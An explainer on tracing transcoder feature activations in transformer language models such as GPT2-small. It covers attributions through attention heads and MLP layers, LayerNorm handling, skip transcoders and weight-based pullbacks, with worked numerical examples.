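# Tracing which earlier tokens drive a feature's activation through attention and MLP layers

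## What is being traced, and the parts of the model it passes through

Feature tracing is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of computations inside neural networks. The aim is to trace an active *feature* in a transformer language model back to the words, or pieces of words, that caused it to activate. A feature is a direction in the model's internal state that is active on certain inputs and inactive on others.

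In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) studied a feature in GPT2-small, a twelve-layer language model, that activates most strongly on semicolons inside academic citations, like the one in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A semicolon is the same symbol in a citation as in a line of code, and GPT2-small processes text from left to right, so whatever separates a citation from other uses of the semicolon must lie in the earlier text, perhaps in the opening parenthesis, the surname or the year. Tracing is a way to find out which of these mattered, and by what route through the model.

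### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token occupies one position in the prompt. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at that position to which every later layer adds its output. In GPT2-small, this vector has 768 numbers.

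The residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because we know which part of the model produced each term in the sum, we can work out how much each earlier part contributed to anything that depends linearly on the stream.

Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and then an MLP layer (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). Writing $l$ for the layer and $t$ for the position, the updates are

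$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

(Both lines omit a normalisation step before each part, which is mostly a rescaling.) Layer numbering starts at zero, so the citation feature, in layer 8, is in the ninth of the twelve layers.

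The second equation involves only position $t$, because an MLP layer reads only the stream at one position and adds its output to the stream at that same position. The first equation includes other positions through the term $x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}$, which stands for the streams at every position up to and including $t$. So if an opening parenthesis at position 31 affects a feature at position 37, the influence must pass through at least one attention head.

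An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head's output at position $t$ has the form

$$\sum_{s \le t} A^{(l,h)}_{t,s}\; W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}$$

The attention weight $A_{t,s}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $t$ that goes to source position $s$. The shares for each $t$ add up to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which is the same for every prompt, determines what the head copies from the source and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the OV circuit (for output and value). They call the part that computes the attention weights, and so determines where the information comes from, the QK circuit (for query and key).

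### A position is not its token

At the first attention layer, "the head attended to position 36" means "the head looked at the word in position 36", because the stream there still holds only the embedding. At later layers this reading can be badly wrong, because the stream at "1969" can also carry the information that a parenthesis opened a few tokens earlier. A head that later copies from this position to the semicolon might be passing on the year, the parenthesis, or a blend of the two.

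Information from different tokens starts mixing early in the network. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports a gradient-based estimate of how much of the state at each position comes from the token at that position, and the median was 30.6% after the first layer. The token was still the largest single contributor to its own position through the first three layers, so it is only a reasonable first guess at the source of the information there. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of GPT2-small, the token embedding's part of the residual stream has a length of about 3.1 at every depth, while the part added by the layers has a length of 6.3 by layer 1 and 9.7 by layer 23. Length is a crude measure of influence, because a feature depends on one direction in the stream and a short vector can matter more than a long one if it points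 the right way. Still, it is not safe to stop a trace at a position in the middle of the network and name the token there as the cause. The trace has to continue back through whatever put the relevant information at that position.

### Why an MLP layer blocks the trace

Tracing through attention layers alone would be fairly easy. With the attention weights held at their values on a given prompt, each head just multiplies by a matrix, and a chain of heads is a chain of matrix products. MLP layers can't be reduced to matrices this way because they include a nonlinear function. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies the nonlinear function to each resulting number (GPT2-small uses a smooth curve, the GELU), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the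 stream has dimensions, or 3,072 per layer in GPT2-small.

Suppose a toy neuron outputs $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features in the stream. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the output is 0. If both are present at strength 1, the output is 1. The contribution of $a$ depends on $b$, so no fixed number describes the link from $a$ to the neuron's output.

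Neurons are mostly poor units for reasoning about a model a few at a time, because individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) mentions one suspected reason, superposition, in which a model spreads each concept across many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

The standard remedy for polysemanticity is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network with one very wide hidden layer. Researchers train it to reproduce a vector from the model, with a penalty that keeps most of the hidden units at zero. The few units that activate, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as surnames or semicolons.

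SAEs work well for describing what the stream contains at one point, but they are much less useful for tracing. A typical SAE feature is a dense combination of neurons, so the path from a feature just before an MLP layer to one just after it runs through thousands of neurons, each responding nonlinearly to its input to a different degree. We can compute a combined slope, which measures how fast the later feature changes as the earlier one changes, but it holds for only one prompt because every neuron is at a different point on its curve on another prompt.

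In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames, before the MLP layer, helps to activate a feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether there are prompts where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later feature isn't. Averaging over many prompts loses information about how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

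### The transcoder

Their solution was to swap the MLP layer for a stand-in that is easier to trace through. A transcoder is a wide network, also with one hidden layer, that learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does. For an MLP input $x$ it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit is one feature, and the number $z_i(x)$ is its activation. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads from the stream. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes back. Training minimises

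$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalizes any difference from the MLP layer's true output. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between the two terms.

An SAE has the same architecture as a transcoder, and its loss differs only in the first term, $\|x - SAE(x)\|_2^2$, which is the squared distance between the SAE's input and its output. An SAE therefore reconstructs a vector at a single point in the model, and both its encoder and decoder vectors belong to that point. Because a transcoder imitates the MLP layer's computation, its encoder vectors belong to the layer's input side and its decoder vectors to the output side. Together they span the nonlinearity that obstructs tracing through the layer.

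A transcoder still contains a nonlinearity, the ReLU, but a simpler one that passes any input above zero through unchanged. An active feature's activation is therefore the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, plus a constant, and the feature's effect on the stream is that activation times a fixed vector. Features at zero contribute nothing on the given prompt, so a trace can skip them. Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions (24,576 per layer for GPT2-small). In one they trained on Pythia-410M, a somewhat larger model, about 44 of 32,768 features were active on an average token. A few dozen active features with plausible meanings are much easier to trace through than an MLP's thousands of neurons, which have curved activation functions and no clear meanings.

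A transcoder only approximates its MLP layer, so a trace through the transcoder misses whatever the layer does that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The difference between their outputs is the transcoder error. SAEs have the same problem. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that substituting a transcoder for an MLP layer hurt next-token prediction no more than substituting an SAE's reconstruction did, at equal sparsity. They also looked at the strongest examples for 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which kind was which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The comparison of prediction quality may slightly favor transcoders, since the learning rate for both came from a search on transcoders alone.

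### Two distinctions

With transcoders, two features can have an *input-independent* connection, whose strength depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt. Multiplying this strength by the relevant activations on a particular prompt gives an *attribution*, the signed amount that one component added to a later feature's activation on that prompt.

An "input-independent" number is one that can be computed without a prompt. It can describe influence from the feature's own position or from an earlier one, as can a number that needs a prompt, so "input-independent" does not mean "independent of context". The examples below come from Dunefsky and colleagues' work on GPT2-small, where tc0[16632]@37 denotes feature 16632 of the layer-0 transcoder at position 37.

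| | Feature's own position | Earlier position, through attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weights alone** | Of all the tokens in the vocabulary, variants of the semicolon would drive tc0[16632] most. | The layer-0 features with the strongest links, through head 1 of layer 9, to certain layer-10 features respond to two-digit numbers. (The layer-10 features help to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year.) |
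| **One prompt** | tc0[16632]@37 contributes strongly to the citation feature at position 37. | tc0[13196]@36, a feature for years, and tc0[10109]@31, one for opening parentheses, contribute to the citation feature at position 37. |

People tend to overlook the top right cell. It concerns tokens elsewhere in the text, but computing it takes no prompt because the head's OV matrix is part of the weights. If the head attends to a position where such a number feature is active, the head pushes the layer-10 feature toward activating. Whether the head attends there depends on the QK circuit and the prompt.

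The left-hand column also needs care because, for the reasons above, "own position" does not quite mean "own token". Even a layer-0 transcoder feature comes after the first attention layer, so earlier tokens can in principle affect it. In practice very little context has arrived by then, so treating these features as single-token detectors is usually safe, but it isn't in higher layers. The feature tc6[11831] also contributed to the citation feature from the semicolon's own position, and its strongest input-independent connections from layer 0 are to semicolon features. Those connections show that a semicolon would drive it, but they don't rule out that six layers of attention had also brought in information from earlier tokens.

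### Where the method comes from

Most of the methods for tracing through attention go back to Elhage and colleagues in 2021. They expanded the output of small transformers into a sum over end-to-end paths that could be inspected separately, and they held the attention weights constant to make the output linear in the tokens. But their models had no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. They acknowledged that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and can't be treated as linear in the same way.

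Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, turned this into a backward procedure. They started from a quantity at the model's output, such as the difference between its scores for "she" and "he", and carried the corresponding vector back through one OV matrix after another. Each step gives the direction that the stream would need to contain at that point to raise the quantity. For MLP layers they used the slope at a chosen input, so the result again depends on that input. A year later, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda kept the backward procedure but replaced the slopes with transcoders. Others had already proposed the transcoder without exploring it, and Dunefsky and colleagues worked out how to trace circuits with it.

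Since 2025, researchers have used transcoders mostly to draw attribution graphs, which map the active features behind a model's output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues drew them for a small 18-layer language model, as groundwork for a companion paper on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers have since extended the method. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it to explain what a concept probe detects, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses it to check a model's written reasoning against its internal computation, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators.

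## Scoring one step back through an MLP or an attention head

Suppose a transcoder feature in layer $l'$ is active at position $t$, as the citation feature is on its semicolon. Write $e'$ for its encoder vector and $b'$ for its bias (its entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$). Because the feature is active, the ReLU makes no difference and the activation is just

$$z' = e' \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{(l',t)} + b'$$

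The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Since the stream is the sum of what each component wrote, its dot product with $e'$ splits into one dot product per component, which is that component's contribution to the activation. Dunefsky and colleagues derive two formulas from this, one for contributions from an earlier transcoder feature and one for those through an attention head.

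### From an earlier transcoder feature

An earlier MLP layer contributes $e' \cdot \text{MLP}(x)$. This is one number for the whole layer, and it doesn't show which concepts inside the layer mattered. Replacing the layer's output with its transcoder's output splits the number up. If feature $i$ of that transcoder has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, then

$$e' \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e') \;+\; b_{\text{dec}} \cdot e'$$

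and the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e')$$

The second factor is the connection between the two features, which doesn't depend on the input. It is positive if the earlier feature writes in the direction that the later one reads, negative if it writes in the opposite direction, which suppresses the later feature, and zero if the two directions are perpendicular. Both features are at the same token position.

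The formula is approximate because any transcoder error $r$ leaves a contribution of $e' \cdot r$ unexplained. A transcoder can be accurate on average and still have an error that points along a particular $e'$, so a good overall score does not guarantee a good decomposition for every feature.

### From an earlier position, through a head

A head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum over source positions $s$. Taking the dot product of $e'$ with one term of this sum gives

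$$e' \cdot \left(A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}\right) \;=\; A_{t,s}\,\left(W_{OV}^{\top} e'\right) \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}$$

where $W_{OV}^{\top}$ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is the attribution of position $s$ through this head. Moving the matrix across the dot product changes nothing numerically, but it produces a useful vector, $W_{OV}^{\top} e'$, which is the *pullback* of $e'$ through the head. It is the direction that the stream at the source must contain in order to drive the target feature once the head has copied it over.

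A high attention weight therefore doesn't guarantee a high attribution, because the head may copy something from that position that the target feature doesn't read. In GPT2-small, heads in the target's own layer and earlier layers can affect the target, because attention comes before the MLP in each layer. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so only heads in earlier layers can affect the target.

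The formula is exact, but it becomes an approximation when the trace goes further back, to the earlier components that built up the stream at $s$. Those components change what the head copies, and they also change the attention weights, which depend on the stream very nonlinearly through a softmax. Dunefsky and colleagues follow Elhage and colleagues in freezing the attention weights at their values on the prompt. A component's score then includes what the head copied from it but leaves out its effect on the attention weights.

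### An example with three dimensions

This example uses a three-dimensional residual stream so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. The target feature has encoder vector $(1, 2, 0)$ and bias $-1$. It is preceded by one attention head, whose OV matrix copies coordinate 1 of the source into coordinate 2 of the destination and discards everything else. The head gives weight 0.75 to token A and 0.25 to token B.

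The stream at A is $(4, 0, 1)$, the sum of A's embedding, $(1, 0, 1)$, and the output of one transcoder feature with activation 3 and decoder vector $(1, 0, 0)$. The stream at B is $(0, 2, 2)$. The stream at the target's position is $(1, 0.5, 0)$ before the head writes to it. The example also treats the attention weights as constants, assumes the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output exactly, and sets the normalisation scale to 1.

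The target reads coordinate 2 with strength 2, and the head fills coordinate 2 from coordinate 1, so the pullback is $(2, 0, 0)$.

| Source | Calculation | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature at A, through the head | 0.75 × 3 × (1, 0, 0)·(2, 0, 0) | 4.5 |
| Embedding of A, through the head | 0.75 × (1, 0, 1)·(2, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Token B, through the head | 0.25 × (0, 2, 2)·(2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Target's own position | (1, 0.5, 0)·(1, 2, 0) | 2 |
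| Target's bias | | −1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

Running the computation forwards gives the same answer. The head writes $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ into coordinate 2, which makes the stream $(1, 3.5, 0)$. The dot product with $(1, 2, 0)$ is 8, and the bias reduces it to 7. This is above zero, so the target is active, as the method requires.

Token B's stream is strong in coordinate 2, which the target reads, but B scores zero because the head never copies that coordinate. The same vector $(0, 2, 2)$ at the target's own position would have contributed 4.

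Token A contributes 6 of the 7, but it isn't 86% of the cause, because attributions are signed amounts. Here the positive terms add up to 8 and the bias subtracts 1. With larger negative terms, a single source can score more than the whole activation.

### Repeating the step

The example stopped at a feature on token A, which raises the question of what activated that feature. To continue, the trace needs a new vector to take the place of $e'$. Call the current vector $v'$, and suppose that the component just scored has attribution $a'$ and reads the stream $x$. Dunefsky and colleagues choose the new vector $v$ so that

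$$v \cdot x = a'$$

With such a vector, scoring the components that wrote to $x$ is the same job as before: take the dot product of $v$ with each of their outputs. For a head reading source position $s$, the new vector is

$$v = A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}^{\top}\, v'$$

and for a transcoder feature with encoder vector $e_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, it is

$$v = (v' \cdot d_i)\, e_i$$

In the second formula, the vector that feature $i$ reads is always $e_i$, and the number in front of it measures how much one unit of the feature's activation contributes to the target at the end of the path. The later part of the path therefore affects only the size and sign of the vector at a transcoder feature, whereas at a head the vector also changes direction.

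A trace can alternate these two steps as often as needed. If an early head feeds a middle-layer feature and a later head copies that feature to the semicolon, the path from the semicolon back to the first token goes through the later head, the feature, and then the early head. Each step takes one matrix multiplication or one dot product. The vector at any stage also works like an encoder vector, so a researcher can compare it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary (a *de-embedding*) without tracing further back.

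### Why the contributions add up

Because the stream $x$ is the sum of everything written to it, the dot products of $v$ with the separate outputs add up to $v \cdot x$. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the attribution of any component, the parent, equals the sum of the attributions of all its inputs:

$$a' = \sum_y v \cdot y$$

where $y$ runs over the outputs of all the earlier heads and transcoder features, the token embedding and the constant biases. Embeddings and biases are the places where a trace ends, because nothing earlier in the model feeds into them.

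The biases are easy to lose here. When Dunefsky and colleagues derive the formula for transcoders, they set the encoder bias aside. But an active feature's activation is $z_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$, so at a transcoder feature the new vector recovers only

$$v \cdot x = (v' \cdot d_i)(z_i - b_i)$$

and the missing piece, $(v' \cdot d_i)\,b_i$, has to go into the sum as an input of its own. The transcoder's decoder bias also needs a term, as do the constant vectors in GPT2-small's attention layers.

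To see the size of the mistake in the example, suppose the feature at A has an encoder vector of $(2, 0, 2)$ and a bias of $-1$, and its input is A's embedding $(1, 0, 1)$. Its activation is $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$, as before. The vector that arrives at A through the head is $0.75 \times (2, 0, 0) = (1.5, 0, 0)$, and its dot product with the feature's decoder vector is 1.5. The new vector is therefore $1.5 \times (2, 0, 2) = (3, 0, 3)$, and A's embedding scores 6 on it. The feature scored 4.5, because its score also includes the bias's contribution of $1.5 \times (-1) = -1.5$.

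A's embedding thus contributes 1.5 to the target directly through the head and 6 through the feature. Adding the feature's bias ($-1.5$), the target's own position (2) and the target's bias ($-1$) again gives 7.

On a real model, summing the attributions of all the inputs is a good check on the code. If the sum doesn't match the parent's attribution, either the code leaves out a term or the transcoder error is large. An exact match shows only that the accounting is complete under the assumptions. The sum would still match exactly if freezing the attention weights had hidden the most interesting part of the computation.

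### The normalisation step

GPT2-small normalises the stream with LayerNorm before each attention layer and each MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds a learned constant. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that every step except the division is a fixed linear operation, which researchers can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The division is nonlinear because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so every component slightly changes the effect of every other.

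Dunefsky and colleagues treat LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant. They take the scale from the prompt by comparing the length of the stream before and after normalisation, and multiply each vector by it on the way back. (Their appendix gives the constant as the length before divided by the length after. A vector going backwards needs the reciprocal, so this looks like a slip in the wording.)

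Part of the evidence for this shortcut comes from Dunefsky and Cohan, who derived the exact gradient of LayerNorm. Passing a vector back through LayerNorm scales it and removes two directions from it: the direction in which all entries are equal, and the direction of the centred stream. Removing two directions usually makes little difference in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They prove that for a randomly chosen vector in $n$ dimensions, the expected change in angle is below $2\arccos\sqrt{1 - 1/(n-1)}$, or about four degrees for GPT2-small's 768 dimensions. On three tasks, they also compared vectors computed with the exact gradient to vectors computed without LayerNorm. The cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction, were 0.998 for predicting pronouns and 0.999 for both telling C from Python and predicting political parties.

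These results cover only the vector's direction. Its length is inversely proportional to the length of the stream, and Dunefsky and Cohan found that average stream lengths varied widely between layers. Without this scale, a trace can still give the right directions, but contributions that passed through one normalisation can't be fairly compared with those that passed through several.

The exact gradient and the frozen-scale gradient can give different scores even when they point in almost the same direction. One of the two directions that the exact gradient removes is the direction of the stream, so its dot product with the stream is zero. This reflects the fact that doubling the whole stream leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged. Attributions computed with a frozen scale add up to the parent's, as the sum rule requires, but those computed with the exact gradient add up to zero (before biases).

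For a single component, the two methods differ most when the component makes up a large part of the stream. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda saw a similar pattern in GPT2-small. He used gradients to predict the results of activation patching, which swaps one internal vector for its value on a slightly different prompt and measures how the output changes. The predictions were good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for whole residual streams and for the first MLP layer. His explanation is that, because of LayerNorm, a change counts as small only if it is small relative to the rest of the stream. He suspects that the predictions failed for the first MLP layer partly because, in GPT2-small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, so its outputs are closer to discrete symbols than to points on a smooth scale.

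Newer measurements are less reassuring, even for heads. On 1,000 text sequences, Baroni and colleagues compared two estimates of how much each head in GPT2-small adds directly to the model's score for the correct next token. One used the frozen LayerNorm scale, and the other recomputed the scale after removing the head's output from the final stream. The estimates differed by 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The difference was zero in a version of GPT2-small that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm's division.

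A small change in scale can cause an error this large, because removing a head rescales everything else in the stream. For example, if the rest of the stream contributes 20 to a score and the head contributes 0.4, a 1% change in scale shifts the rest's contribution by 0.2, which is half the head's contribution.

Baroni and colleagues measured effects on the final output, so the 49% may not hold for features inside the model, although the same arithmetic applies to them. With a frozen scale, an attribution correctly describes how the stream on this prompt adds up to the activation, but it is a much rougher guide to what would happen if the component were removed. Removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching either, so much of that method's error probably comes from the other nonlinearities.

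### The same numbers from a gradient

The vectors in a trace are gradients. Each entry measures how fast the target's activation changes as the corresponding entry of the stream changes. Carrying a vector back through successive components applies the chain rule from calculus, and Dunefsky and colleagues note that the resemblance to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when training a network, is no coincidence. An attribution is a component's output multiplied by the gradient with respect to that output, a long-established score called *input-times-gradient*.

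In the example, raising the activation of the feature at A from 3 to 4 makes the head write an extra 0.75 into coordinate 2. The target reads this coordinate with strength 2, so its activation rises by 1.5. Multiplying this slope of 1.5 by the feature's activation of 3 gives the 4.5 in the table. The values match because an active feature has a ReLU slope of 1 and everything else on the path is a constant.

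Standard software can therefore compute these scores if it treats the attention weights and the LayerNorm scales as constants. However, an ordinary gradient adds all the routes together. For A's embedding it would give 7.5, while the step-by-step method gives 1.5 for the direct route and 6 for the route through the feature. These separate scores are needed to describe the mechanism.

For a linear function, a component's input-times-gradient is exactly how much the output would fall if that component were removed. Here this holds only as long as no ReLU switches on or off. In the example, removing token A's contribution of 6 takes the target from 7 to 1, as the score predicts. Also removing the contribution of 2 from the target's own position would take it to $-1$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The activation would then have fallen by 7 in total, although the two attributions add up to 8.

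### The older route through an MLP layer

Dunefsky and Cohan's earlier procedure carried a vector back through an MLP layer by using the layer's gradient at one chosen input. If neuron $k$ reads the direction $w_k$, writes the direction $u_k$, and applies the nonlinear function $g$ to its input $p_k(x)$, the new vector is

$$v = \sum_k (v' \cdot u_k)\; g'\!\left(p_k(x)\right)\, w_k$$

where $g'$ is the slope of $g$. The directions $w_k$ and $u_k$ are fixed weights, but the slopes depend on $x$, so on another prompt the sum mixes the same directions in different proportions and points somewhere else.

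For example, suppose a GELU neuron's input is 3 on one prompt and $-1$ on another. Its slope is about 1.01 on the first prompt and about $-0.08$ on the second. An earlier feature that pushes the neuron's input up will raise its output on the first prompt and slightly lower it on the second. So a link computed on one prompt can have the wrong sign on another.

Transcoders don't remove this dependence altogether. The gradient through a whole transcoder is

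$$v = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} (v' \cdot d_i)\; e_i$$

and the set of active features changes with the prompt. But each feature is either fully in the sum or absent from it, and its term is the same whenever it appears. A researcher can study one term, learn which inputs drive it, and use the result on every prompt where the feature is active. In the neuron version, every term changes from prompt to prompt.

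The gradient of a GELU layer also breaks the sum rule. A ReLU that is on passes its input through, so slope times input equals the output. For an input of $-1$, a GELU neuron outputs about $-0.16$, but slope times input gives $+0.08$. The approximation therefore needs a correction term for each neuron, which also changes with the prompt. These errors can build up when a path crosses several MLP layers.

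The older method has the advantage of using only the model's own weights, so there is no transcoder to train and no transcoder error. Near the chosen input, its trace describes the MLP layer itself, whereas a transcoder trace describes an approximation of the layer. Which method's error is worse depends on how good the transcoder is and how far the researcher wants to generalise beyond the prompt.

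### Skip transcoders add a linear path

One way to reduce transcoder error is to give the transcoder an easier job. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the *skip transcoder*, which adds a plain matrix multiplication alongside the features:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK replaces the sparsity penalty by keeping the $k$ largest values and setting the rest to zero, so exactly $k$ features are active on each token. With only a few dozen features active at a time, an ordinary transcoder's output can respond to a small change in its input along only a few dozen directions, whereas an MLP layer's output can respond along many more. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ supplies the missing directions, at least for the linear part of the layer's behaviour.

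For tracing, this means one more term at every MLP layer. The features contribute as before, with the set of $k$ active features held fixed, and the skip connection contributes

$$v' \cdot (W_{\text{skip}}\,x) = (W_{\text{skip}}^{\top} v') \cdot x$$

The new vector is $W_{\text{skip}}^{\top} v'$. The arithmetic is the same as for an attention head that always attends only to its own position. Since $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a fixed matrix, the strength of a link through it from an earlier feature to a later one still depends only on the weights.

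However, the skip path makes a trace harder to read. It is active on every prompt and has no features that a person could name. It also adds routes, because a path that crosses an MLP layer without passing through a feature can now either bypass the layer through the residual stream or go through the skip matrix. Across three MLP layers, this makes eight featureless routes instead of one.

In return, a skip transcoder imitates the MLP layer more closely. In Pythia-160M with 32 active features per token, replacing an MLP layer's output with a skip transcoder's raised the model's prediction loss by 0.73%, compared with 1.23% for an ordinary transcoder and 1.10% for an SAE. With 64 active features, the increases were 0.59%, 1.46% and 0.79%. An ordinary transcoder should not get worse with more active features, so these numbers contain some noise. Automated scores for how well a language model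 could explain the features were slightly higher with the skip connection than without it.

Ordinary transcoders did worse than SAEs in this test, but Dunefsky and colleagues had found them at least as good. The disagreement is hard to interpret because the training methods differed and Paulo and colleagues compared all three designs on only one small model. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability (2025)* also focuses on skip transcoders, on the grounds that the skip connection fixes the ordinary transcoder's occasional disadvantage in reconstruction.

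Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for tracing circuits because of their lower error, but did not test this. They also did not establish what the skip matrix has learned. If a large share of a feature's attribution passes through that matrix, the attributions may add up very well while the trace explains less of what the MLP layer did.

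## Reading connections from the weights alone

The attribution from an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the connection between them. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so a researcher can compute the connections from the weights in advance, for thousands of earlier features at once. These connections show which earlier features would drive the later one in general, whereas attributions show which ones did so on a particular prompt.

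### Pullbacks to features and to the vocabulary

Suppose a later feature has encoder vector $e'$ and an earlier transcoder has decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The pullback to that transcoder is

$$p = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\, e'$$

This is a list with one number per earlier feature, or 24,576 numbers for a GPT2-small transcoder. Entry $i$ is the connection $d_i \cdot e'$ from feature $i$. This connection covers only the direct route through the residual stream, not routes through other features in between.

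Replacing the decoder matrix with the model's embedding matrix $W_E$ gives the de-embedding, $W_E^{\top} e'$, which has one score for each of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For one layer-0 feature in GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. That label is a human judgement based on the scores, and it looks a little narrow because "-chenko" is a Ukrainian ending and "-oglu" a Turkish one.

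De-embeddings are easiest to trust in layer 0. For features in later layers, Dunefsky and colleagues mostly pulled the feature back to layer 0 and then de-embedded the layer-0 features with the strongest connections to it. The two most strongly connected to the layer-6 feature tc6[21046] were tc0[16382], whose top tokens include "kowski" and "owicz", and tc0[5468], whose top tokens include "Burnett" and "Hawkins". Together, the lists suggest that the layer-6 feature responds to surnames of any origin.

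For influence from an earlier position, the pullback through a head, $W_{OV}^{\top} e'$, takes the place of $e'$. Its de-embedding, $W_E^{\top} W_{OV}^{\top} e'$, scores how much each token would drive the later feature if the head gave all its attention to that token's embedding. The two de-embeddings of the same feature can be very different. In the three-dimensional example from the last section, the target's encoder vector was $(1, 2, 0)$ and its pullback through the head was $(2, 0, 0)$. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the scores might be:

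| Token embedding | At the feature's own position | Through the head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (3, −1, 0) | 1 | 6 |

The third token drives the feature most through the head, but ties for weakest at the feature's own position.

Dunefsky and colleagues found in their case studies that pullbacks through attention tended to be harder to interpret. For a layer-8 feature that fires on the word "All", the pullback through head 11 of layer 4 led to several seemingly unrelated features. The pullbacks through two heads in layers 1 and 2 led to punctuation, which makes more sense because punctuation can precede a capitalised word. Part of the difficulty may be that a head in GPT2-small can write to only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. If the later feature reads mostly from the other dimensions, every score is tiny, but sorting them still produces a top ten.

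### What a connection leaves open

A connection gives the effect on the later feature if the earlier one fires. For a connection through an attention head, the head must also attend to the right position. The connection doesn't show whether either condition is ever met.

On one prompt, the layer-0 features that contributed most to the layer-6 surname feature were 23899, 16267 and 4328. The top two features in the surname feature's pullback were not among them. This can happen because many layer-0 features have some connection to the surname feature, but only a few of them are active on any one token.

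Comparing the sizes of two connections can also mislead, because features differ in how strongly they usually activate. A connection of 0.5 from a feature that typically activates at 10 matters more than a connection of 2 from a feature that typically activates at 1.

The team that trained the GPT2-small transcoders tested how well pullbacks predict which earlier features matter in practice, using two cases from their investigations. These were the connections from layer 0 to feature 12450 of layer 5 and from layer 2 to feature 89 of layer 8. In each case, they ranked the earlier features by pullback and again by mean attribution over a dataset. For every $k$ from 1 to 100, they measured the proportion of features that appeared in the top $k$ of both rankings. They published the agreement as two curves but didn't draw a general conclusion, which two hand-picked cases couldn't have supported.

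Because the connection is the same on every prompt, a feature's mean attribution is its connection times its average activation on the text. The pullback ranking and the mean attribution ranking can therefore differ only because some features fire more often, or more strongly, than others. A feature that is near the top of the pullback ranking but missing from the other has a strong connection and a low average activation on the text.

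### The greater-than circuit

GPT2-small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour in 2023, found that the layer-10 MLP plays an important part, and examined that layer neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same behaviour with transcoders, in their most detailed use of connections through an attention head.

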